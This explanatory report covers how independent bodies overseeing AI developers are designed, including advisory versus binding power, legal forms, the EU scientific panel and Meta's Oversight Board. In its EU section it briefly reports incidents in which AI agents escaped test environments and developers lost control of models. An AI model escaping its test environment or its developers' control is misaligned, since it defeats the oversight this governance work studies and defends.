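# Independent bodies with limited authority over AI: how they are designed, bounded and founded

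## What limited authority over AI means

Companies that develop advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves whether to train a larger model, when to release it, which requests it refuses and whose account to close. Some have given part of such a decision to a body outside their management. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts on its platforms, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses company directors, and OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee within its board. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for the leading developers, and statutes in Illinois and California give outside auditors a role.

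In a looser arrangement, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to a White House statement from early December, reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the signatories promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

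An *oversight body* is any foundation, trust, board, committee or other organisation whose job is to check a developer's decisions from outside its management. It has *limited authority* if it can bind the developer only on stated matters and under stated conditions. A body that could bind the developer on everything would in effect run the company.

### Why anyone would give up part of a decision

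A developer earns nothing from a model it holds back. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) compared this problem with the one facing the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause. Without such protection, a president could overstimulate the economy before every election and leave the country to deal with the damage later. Caputo found no comparable protection inside OpenAI at the time. The chief executive, after consulting the board, appointed the group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, and the board then relied on that group for its information about risk.

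Good intentions don't free an AI company from competitive pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The remark is quoted in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board. An outside body with power over one company can make such a promise harder to drop, but it can't slow the company's rivals. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) begins with this problem, that each company can slow its own pace but none can slow the others. A body that is good at holding one developer to its word may be no use for holding several to a common rule.

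*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how self-checking has gone in other industries. Publishing more information would be of limited help, because many of the details that matter for safety are confidential for good reasons and most readers could not interpret them. Financial auditing deals with the same problem by letting an expert see the private records and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

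*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that under the leading developers' voluntary commitments, as they stood in April, self-reporting was the only accountability mechanism and no institution could compel a developer to change, delay or withdraw a release. The second claim no longer held after June, when the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, that the US government could switch off the most powerful models overnight.

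Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility to oversee AI, which is a reason not to leave the job to a state agency. Speed is certainly a problem. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would create a regulator for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) that could impose significant penalties, but it published no draft law, thresholds or starting date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In the United States, the three companies behind the planned standards body first wanted federal oversight for it. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to reporting by The Information, cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

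The other worry is that an agency that answers to a government can end up taking that government's side in its disputes. The US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Just Security essay reports that some commentators read the label as retaliation. Companies also have a more self-interested reason to prefer a private body, since it may spare them another sudden shutdown. TechCentral largely attributes the industry's support for a standards body to this motive.

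None of this shows that a private body is better than a public one. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would allow industry bodies only a narrow role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Caputo, who wants stronger bodies inside companies, still thinks external regulation is necessary. The arguments for a private body are mostly about time and skill, and the arguments against it are about whom it answers to, so a person can accept both. That is one reason to limit its authority and leave room for a law later.

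Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on that history to consider delegating governance decisions to AI systems. It suggests delegating carefully, within limits, and with a process of review, which is advice that also fits human delegates. A delegate needs enough power to be useful, but not so much that it becomes another body in need of oversight.

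### Binding, advising and overriding

The quickest way to classify an oversight body is by what happens when the developer disagrees with it. A *binding decision* is one that the developer has committed to carry out, or must carry out by law, even if it disagrees. A *recommendation* is advice that the developer may refuse, though it must sometimes respond publicly. An *advisory board* only gives recommendations, and the developer can usually ignore or dissolve it.

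The founding document, or *charter*, states the body's purpose, powers and limits, and the rules for changing them. Those rules often include an *override*, a lawful way for the developer or its shareholders to set aside, amend or abolish the body's power. A body whose decisions are binding can therefore still lose that power if the developer is allowed to rewrite the charter.

Promises with no body to enforce them do not count as limited authority over AI. In the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, ten AI companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, nobody yet knows how these commitments will be enforced.

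### The developer, the model and the user

*Enforcement* means applying a rule with consequences. In AI, the consequences can fall on a developer, a model or a user, and people who call for "independent oversight" do not always say which they mean.

Enforcement on the developer concerns whether the company may train or release a particular system. Rosenbacke and colleagues list three actions that an outsider might halt: a training run above a stated amount of computing power, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. These decisions also depend on how the company operates. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, so they want auditors to examine security practices and internal decision-making too.

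A body with authority over a model judges whether it meets a standard. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers submit their most advanced models to a standards body up to thirty days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. But models keep changing between tests, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that certification at a single moment fails for such systems. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

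For the user, the question is whether the company was right to block an account or an output. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only appeal is often to more AI. On outputs, Meta's Oversight Board has suggested that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, 2026).

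Users mostly complain that the company enforced its rules too strictly, whereas critics of a release complain that it enforced them too loosely. A company can restore a wrongly closed account months later, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over decisions of that kind exists only if somebody can intervene beforehand. So a good record in user appeals is rather weak evidence that the same design would work for releases.

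### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

An oversight body may hold one of the following powers or several.

1. To be informed. The developer must report certain events, as California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report safety incidents.
2. To inspect. From 2028 large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and open to it all the materials it reasonably needs.
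3. To recommend and be answered. Meta's Oversight Board advises Meta on its policies, then tracks and publishes what Meta does about the advice.
4. To decide a single case. The same board can overturn Meta's removal of a particular post, and Meta has undertaken to comply.
5. To delay or stop a release. Under the later stage of Hassabis's plan, a frontier model that failed the standards body's tests could not go on the US market.
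6. To appoint or remove directors. Anthropic's trust chooses members of the board to which the chief executive answers.
7. To fine or exclude. A standards body could fine a developer for hiding an incident, or expel it; the founders of the planned one have not set out its enforcement powers.

The details of the Illinois law come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and, on the auditor's access, from WSGR Data Advisor.

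Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count the first three as control. Their definition requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action in time to make a difference, and who answer for failing to do so. Warning, auditing, publishing and recommending do not meet this definition. It seems right as a test of whether anyone can say no to a developer, but it undervalues inspection, which obliges the developer to open its records even if it need not change its plans afterwards.

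The stronger powers also depend on the weaker ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developers currently choose whether to give outsiders access to their models, and they grant it one release at a time under a confidentiality agreement. If a body could stop a release but saw only what the developer chose to show, it would seldom find grounds to do so.

The order of the list is rough in places, because which power is stronger depends on the emergency. A power to stop a release takes effect at once but covers one decision, while a power over directors reaches every decision the company makes, but slowly and through other people. A body can also hold a power without using it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them over several years, but never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed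 over a weekend in 2023. They therefore ask for evidence that somebody has used a stop, or at least tested it under independent observation.

### Legal forms and where their authority comes from

A body's name is little guide to its power, because a "board" may be a committee of directors, a panel of outside experts or a separate organisation. Its power over the developer depends on the source of its authority, and the four main sources are contract, rights attached to shares, charity law and statute.

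| Legal form | In plain words | Source of its authority over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A non-profit organisation without owners, which its board runs for a stated purpose | Charity law holds the board to the purpose; control of a company also takes shares or a right to appoint directors |
| Purpose trust | Trustees hold property to achieve a stated purpose instead of to benefit named people | Share rights, when the property is a special class of the developer's shares |
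| Board committee | A few directors who carry out a task for the full board | The company's own rules, and behind them the share rights of those who elect the board |
| Self-regulatory organisation | A private body that an industry funds and that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency's supervision | A membership contract, and statute where the law requires membership or backs the rules |
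| Licensed verifier | An outside auditor or evaluator with official approval to check a developer's safety claims | Statute, together with the contract under which the developer hires it |

Some bodies combine forms. Meta's Oversight Board can decide cases because Meta has promised to carry out its decisions, and its money comes from a trust that only Meta pays into. An *independent verifier*, the broader term for an outside auditor or evaluator with a mandate to check safety claims, may work under a private contract and hold no licence.

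A *public benefit corporation*, the form Anthropic takes, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The directors do the weighing themselves, so the form adds no outside check, though it is easy to mistake for an oversight body.

The source of authority largely determines who can take it away. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it or let it lapse. Shareholders may be able to vote away a special right, depending on the majority the company's charter requires. A charity's board has less freedom, because a public official, usually the state attorney general in the United States, can go to court if the board departs from the charity's purpose. Only a legislature can repeal a statute, though courts can strike one down.

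A firm legal basis doesn't necessarily give a body strong powers. The Illinois auditor has a statute behind it and may inspect and report, whereas Anthropic's trust has a say over who governs the company without any AI statute behind it. California took another route in September 2026 with SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive explains that the law sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that a companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

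The source of a body's authority can also change. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found and suspended or expelled those that failed. Its authority came from an agreement among the banks, and statute took over later. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect AI oversight to move from contract to law in the same way. The clearing house shows that such a change is possible, but AI developers may lack the banks' reason for policing one another, which was that a run on one bank could quickly spread to others.

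### The order of the work

The founders of an oversight body first have to settle whether it will advise or make binding decisions, because the rest of the design depends on the answer. Next, they have to set limits in wording precise enough to hold when the developer dislikes a decision. It makes sense to choose the body's power only after that: a say over directors, the ability to stop releases, common standards for many developers, or a mandate for outside auditors. The founders then have to protect the body from the companies that pay for it and control its information. The last stage is the *founding period*, the time between the body's announcement and its first binding decision, when the founders appoint members, secure money and access, and test the procedures while the developer continues to release models.

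## Choosing between an advisory board and a body whose decisions bind

Google announced an outside council on AI in March 2019, with biographies of its eight members and a plan for four meetings. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) hoped the council would inform Google's work, but didn't say what Google would have to do if the members objected to a product. Readers can ask five questions about any announced body to help fill gaps like this.

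- *What happens if the developer disagrees?* A duty to publish reasons makes a refusal more costly, but the body has authority only if the developer must comply or else use an override that the charter spells out.
- *Who can dismiss the members?* Members whom management can remove at will have a reason to avoid annoying it.
- *Who sets the agenda?* If the body considers only what the developer sends, it can't object to a plan that it never hears about.
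- *Can the body see what it asks for?* An outside board has public information and whatever the company decides to share. The company might withhold the rest, send it late or bury it in long documents, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn.
- *Who can go to court if the developer ignores the body?* If nobody can, compliance depends on goodwill and bad publicity.

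A body that fails the question about disagreement is advisory, even if it does well on the other questions. Those questions are still worth asking about an advisory board, because the answers show how good its advice can be and how easily the developer can get rid of the board.

### What became of four advisory bodies

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was to discuss topics such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary. Mobile World Live reported that Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, left within a week, saying on Twitter that the council was not the "right forum" for key ethical issues. Google employees petitioned to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, over opinions on immigration and LGBTQ rights that they attributed to her. Some commentators also objected to a member whose drone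 company had links to the US military. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it with an editor's note on the blog post that had introduced it.

Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments can threaten a board's survival, and they suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should often make them. That seems right, but the council also had no protection against being closed by Google. A fixed-term contract would have made it harder to close, although members under so much attack might not have achieved much.

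Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board of eleven members that held two official meetings a year and lasted three years. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. The company later created a council to give feedback on a limited number of products. The ethics board failed because it did not control its agenda. Its members could comment on what they saw, but they could not make Axon show them the drone plan before announcing it.

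Microsoft's AETHER committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leadership on the challenges and opportunities of AI. Schuett and colleagues report that it has 20 members and regularly invites engineers to its working groups. They counted it among the existing boards in 2023, so unlike Google's council, it had survived. Its survival is not much evidence of influence, however, because management can accept or shelve an internal committee's advice, or disband the committee, without telling anyone.

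OpenAI, which has a nonprofit at the top of its corporate structure, convened a commission in April 2025 to advise on how its philanthropy could address long-term problems. The Decoder listed four advisers, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, and a convener, Daniel Zingale. They had 90 days to produce a preliminary report. The commission's July report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), proposed new kinds of philanthropy, including a corps of researchers who would bring AI expertise to nonprofits. According to Newsday, the commission also urged that a nonprofit keep control of OpenAI because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern.

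The recommendations did not bind OpenAI. Its board published the report with a statement from OpenAI thanking the members for their work. The commission was evidently free to raise an awkward subject, whereas Axon's board could not raise the drones. But even if OpenAI follows the commission's advice, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the advice made any difference, because the company had its own reasons for settling the question of control.

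### The options in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices. They base their judgements on reasoning and a handful of cases, not measured results, and say no single design fits every company.

| Choice | Main options | How Schuett and colleagues assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors; oversee releases; support risk assessments; review risk management; interpret the company's principles; receive whistleblowers | Releases are among the most important points at which to intervene. Advice to directors helps only if they are willing to act. Help with risk assessments may make other teams less thorough. A review of risk management adds little where internal audit already does the job. Interpreting principles works better if the principles are public. Receiving whistleblowers is promising but could easily make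 things worse. |
| Legal structure | A separate entity with a contract, or a group inside the company | A separate entity is more independent and can bind the company, but it learns more slowly how the company works, and few companies will accept it. An internal group gets information more easily but has little legal power. |
| Membership | The company or a formation committee picks the first members; the board or the company picks later ones; members work full-time or part-time | A board that picks its own later members is more independent. Full-time members understand the company better but are expensive and hard to find. |
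| Decision rules | Simple or larger majorities; regular or emergency meetings; binding or non-binding decisions | Very high voting thresholds favour inaction. A board that can hold extra meetings only at the company's request can't respond properly to emergencies. |
| Resources | Direct or indirect funding; information from the company or from the board's own enquiries; outside experts | Indirect funding is better for independence. The board should cross-check several sources. Outside experts may repeat work that the company has already commissioned. |

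Legal structure matters most in deciding whether a board's decisions should bind. According to the paper, it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, because the company would be making a promise to a part of itself. A company and an external board can sign a contract that makes decisions binding and sets penalties for ignoring them. Even then, the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. A large developer could find it cheaper to pay a small penalty than to delay a model, so such a contract may not make it comply.

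The contract also has to say whether the company can override a decision. One option the paper mentions is to let the directors do so by the same voting majority that the board reached. The directors could then reverse an 11 to 9 decision with a narrow majority, but would have to be unanimous to reverse a unanimous one.

### Advice to someone who can act on it

The four advisory bodies advised the company whose conduct they were reviewing, whereas the European Union's scientific panel on AI advises a public authority with power over AI companies. The EU's AI Act created the panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

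The panel's strongest instrument is the *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning about a particular model. Under *Article 90* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, a class with extra duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

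The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure:

1. Members prepare an alert, on their own initiative if they wish.
2. At least a simple majority of all members must approve it, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
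4. The office either closes the alert or uses its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting measures from the developer.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert, but it has no duty to. Anyone who read only the explanatory passage at the front of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces, would overestimate the panel's authority, because that passage describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

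On the other questions, the panel does better than a company's own board. The Commission can dismiss an expert who loses independence or breaks confidentiality, but the regulation does not list an unwelcome opinion as a ground, and developers have no say in the decision. The panel also controls part of its agenda, though the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may not be paid.

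The panel's access to information is weaker. Only a rapporteur, a member whom the Commission or the panel's secretariat has appointed to lead the task, can request a developer's documents, and the request needs the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the other contributors to the task see the documents. The office must give reasons if it refuses a request, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert, and gives the panel no way to challenge a closure in court.

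A body with no other source of power depends heavily on its expertise. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that member states had pressed for national quotas, under which at least 48 of the 60 seats go to nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. He wanted the Commission to favour people outside the AI companies who had tested advanced models, and doubted that every small state could supply someone suitable. The regulation lets the Commission depart from the rule of one expert per country to cover the necessary skills. The final list includes a member each from Malta and Cyprus, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio from Canada.

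There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. The page records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

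The panel may have had some influence without an alert. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office followed the experts' advice when it asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November the office sent them more specific questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The incidents were so well known by October that the office would probably have asked about them even without the experts' advice.

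Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans formal investigations, which could start in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The effect of such advice depends on the authority that receives it. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The panel's experts also took office late, with only two months left of the year before full enforcement powers began in August 2026. In July 2025 the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year (Bertuzzi, 2025).

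### Which tasks suit advice, and which need binding power

Advice is quicker to give than a binding ruling. A few experts can tell a company that its test for dangerous biology knowledge is badly designed, and the company can fix it the same week. A binding ruling on the same test would need an agreed standard, a vote and probably a chance for the company to reply.

Candour can be an advantage of an advisory board, since engineers may show an unfinished safety analysis more readily to advisers than to people who could use it to stop their project. However, Schuett and colleagues note that members of an internal board find it much harder to take an adversarial role or to talk openly about risks when the remedy would cost money. An internal advisory board may therefore learn more about the company than an outside one but be less willing to criticise it.

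Advisers are also easier to recruit. Many of the best experts have other jobs and can spare a few hours a month. They would probably hesitate to join a body whose decisions could cost a developer a lot of money and expose its members to lawsuits, unless somebody protected them from liability.

However, advice is least reliable when a developer has the most to gain from ignoring it. Directors who already care about a risk will listen, but they least need an outside check. Schuett and colleagues expect binding boards to be more effective and more credible for this reason, though they also expect many companies to oppose them. Advisers whom a company ignores can publish their objections, resign, or hope that employees and shareholders apply pressure. The Axon advisers who resigned made their protest public but lost any say over the company's next product.

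An advisory board suits questions for which nobody could write a rule in advance, such as which research to favour, whether a partnership carries hidden risks, or how to measure a new capability. Binding decisions on research priorities would turn a body into a second management team. Advice is also safer while a body is new and still likely to make mistakes.

Binding power suits narrow decisions where the founders can set a standard in advance, particularly if the developer has a strong interest in one answer. Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case, since nobody can take them back. User appeals are also suitable, because each decision is small and easy for the company to carry out. Meta's Oversight Board works roughly this way, making binding decisions on individual posts and recommendations on policy.

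Risk assessment falls in between. Outside experts can improve an assessment as advisers, but if they later have to decide on the release, they will be judging their own work. It would be better to give the two jobs to different people. Founders who cannot get a developer to accept binding decisions can instead ask that it be required to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons and by a deadline, or have the advice go to a regulator that can act on it.

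### Signs that a "binding" body only advises

Some bodies have names that suggest they make decisions, but they only give advice. The charter is the first place to check. Phrases such as "will consider" or "will take into account" indicate an advisory role, as does wording that says someone else "may" exercise a power. If the directors can override the body by an ordinary vote, without giving reasons, it has little more than a right to be heard.

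Procedure can have the same effect. If the developer chooses which cases the body receives, it can hold back the ones it expects to lose. If a time limit starts only when the file is complete, whoever decides when it is complete controls the timetable. Meetings can also be too far apart. Google's council planned four a year and Axon's board held two. A developer that releases several models between meetings will have made most of its decisions before the members can discuss them together.

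Who can enforce a decision also matters. Usually only the parties to a contract can sue over it, so a lawsuit is unlikely if the only party besides the developer is an entity whose managers the developer appoints.

The best evidence that a body's decisions bind is a case in which it made the developer do something the developer had publicly opposed. A long record of compliance is weak evidence if the developer would have made the same decisions anyway. A new body may have no such case yet, so outsiders can judge it only by its charter.

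## Writing the limits of the body's authority

Meta's Oversight Board has issued decisions since January 2021, so its founding documents show how written limits work in practice. Its charter sets the framework, its bylaws add the procedure, and the charter prevails if the two conflict. Anyone drafting such documents has to settle the same eight matters: what the body may rule on, who may bring a case, what standard it applies, what remedies it can order, what deadlines apply, what is excluded, what the company may do in an emergency, and who decides jurisdiction disputes.

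### Which cases the Board may hear

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) gives it five powers. It can request information from Meta, interpret Meta's content policies, tell Meta to allow or remove a post, reverse a designation that led to enforcement (such as a finding of graphic violence that puts a warning screen over a post), and publish its reasons. It has no powers that the charter does not expressly define, so it has no say over subjects the drafters overlooked.

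The June 2025 bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) narrow the subject matter further. Users can appeal about individual posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They can't appeal about marketplace listings, fundraisers, private messages, spam, or anything on WhatsApp or Messenger, and the Board doesn't hear disputes over intellectual property. The bylaws list groups, pages, profiles and advertisements as things users will be able to appeal about "in the future", but give no date.

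Either the person who posted the content or someone who reported it to Meta can bring a case, but they must first exhaust Meta's own appeals and then apply within 15 days. Meta can also refer cases. Applicants need an active Facebook or Instagram account, so the rule as written excludes anyone who has lost their only account to a ban.

The Oversight Board's first ruling on a permanent account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), came about only because Meta referred the case. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban. It also received more than 750 public comments, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong, and it acknowledged that its charter and bylaws give it no authority to hear such complaints as appeals.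 The digital-rights organisation SMEX described the decision as extending the Board's mandate, though the extension was only a pilot and had Meta's agreement. The Board plans to take more account cases, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, but it is unclear whether Meta will change its policies in response to this one.

The Board asks whether Meta followed its own content policies and values, and pays particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. Its earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts are similar. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, argues that a company should not be able to change the standard it is judged by whenever that is convenient, and points to international human rights law as one it can't change.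 The charter only partly meets this demand, because human rights norms inform the review but the test remains Meta's policies and values, and Meta can rewrite its policies.

### From appeal to decision

A standard case goes through six steps.

1. A committee of at least three members selects the case by majority vote, normally within 90 days of the appeal. It looks for cases that could guide future decisions and policies, and a majority of the full Board can override its choice.
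2. Staff assign the case to a panel of five, at random where members are available. At least one panellist comes from the region that the post mainly affects.
3. Meta supplies the post, its history and the company's reasons. The user can submit a statement, and the panel can consult outside experts.
4. The panel deliberates in private and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a majority decides, and nobody may abstain.
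5. The full Board reads the draft. A majority can send the case to a new panel.
6. The Board publishes the decision, and Meta has seven days to carry it out.

The Board aims to publish a decision within 90 days of announcing that it has selected a case. If every step took the full time, a user would wait at least 187 days from the appeal to the result. The account case missed the 90-day target. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates the selection to 20 January, 135 days before the Board ruled on 4 June.

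Urgent cases can receive an expedited review, with a limit of 30 days. Meta can request one, and the co-chairs decide whether to accept. The co-chairs can also propose one, but they need Meta's consent. If Meta admits its mistake after the Board brings a case to its attention, the Board may follow a shorter process and publish a summary decision.

### What Meta must do with a ruling

Meta has to carry out the decision on the post itself unless doing so could violate the law. A clause about "identical content with parallel context", roughly the same material in a similar setting, determines whether the decision also covers other copies. Facebook, as Meta was then called, said in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) that the Board could ask it to apply a decision to other copies, and promised to do so as far as was technically and operationally feasible.

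The charter is weaker, obliging Meta only to analyse whether applying the decision to the copies is feasible. The bylaws add that Meta will look for copies and act on them promptly if it determines that it has the capacity. Meta may have good reasons for saying no, since image-matching software can't easily tell a news report from a threat. But neither document gives the Board a way to check those reasons.

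Anything broader is a recommendation, which Meta must consider in its policy process and respond to publicly within 60 days, but may refuse. According to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026), the Board ordered Meta in a June 2026 case to remove a sexualised deepfake video from Instagram and also called for a general rule that treats such impersonations as non-consensual by default. Meta had to remove the video, but it can decide whether to adopt the rule for future cases.

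### Exclusions, emergencies and disputes over jurisdiction

The widest exclusion in the bylaws concerns content that is unlawful in any jurisdiction connected with it. The Board can't hear a case about such content if a decision to allow it could lead to "adverse governmental action" against Meta, its employees or the Board's members. That phrase could cover a heavy fine, or perhaps just an official's threat to block the service. In a country that outlaws criticism of its rulers, the exclusion might apply to the posts that most need independent review. The charter has a narrower version that applies "in limited circumstances" and refers to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. Since the charter prevails over the bylaws, the Board could argue against a very broad reading.

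The clause on information is also loose. The Board may ask for more than the basic file, but Meta can refuse if it determines that the material isn't reasonably required, isn't technically feasible to provide, or raises legal, privacy or safety "concerns". Meta could easily claim such a concern. The wording has not always done harm, since Meta answered all the Board's questions in the account case, but a founder should still draft the clause for a developer that wants to hide something.

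In an emergency, Meta may remove disputed content or leave it up while the Board considers the case, provided it accepts the final decision. This works for posts because Meta can usually restore or remove them later, but it would be useless for an irreversible action, such as publishing a model's weights.

Meta decides whether a case is legally ineligible, and must promptly tell the Board which criterion applies and why. Neither document provides for an appeal against that decision. The Board has full discretion only over which eligible cases to take. A charter could instead let the body rule on its own jurisdiction, as arbitrators commonly do, and have a neutral person hear the company's objections.

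Whoever can amend the documents can also change the limits. Any change to the charter needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees, who oversee the trust that funds the Board. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that contains the exclusions, but two-thirds of the Board must consent if the change would take away an authority the Board already has. To amend the part on how users appeal, Meta need only consult the Board and get the consent of the individual managers (the same people as the individual trustees), who may not withhold it unreasonably. Meta could therefore probably shorten the 15-day window for appeals without the Board's agreement.

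### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) has the latest full-year figures. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight cases from Meta, a third more than in 2023. It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of these, 31 were summary decisions, in which Meta had already reversed its original decision, and 34 were full or expedited rulings, about one for every 16,400 appeals. By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions since its launch, according to Yoshino and Lemos.

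The Board made 48 recommendations in 2024 and had made 317 since 2021. Its staff check what Meta has done and require evidence before they count a recommendation as implemented.

| Status on 18 August 2025, by the Board's count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
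| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The rows add up to 315, two fewer than the report's total. According to the report, 74% of the recommendations are implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does. Only 34% have published proof of full or partial implementation.

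The Oversight Board's five-year report of December 2025, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, dropped the distinction and stated that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos, citing the Board, write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part". The August table supports a figure that high only if promises and work in progress count as adoption.

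By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). In an appendix, Meta listed 89 recommendations by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 with no further updates. Both Meta and the Board have an interest in making the arrangement look successful, and neither published an outside audit of its figures with these reports.

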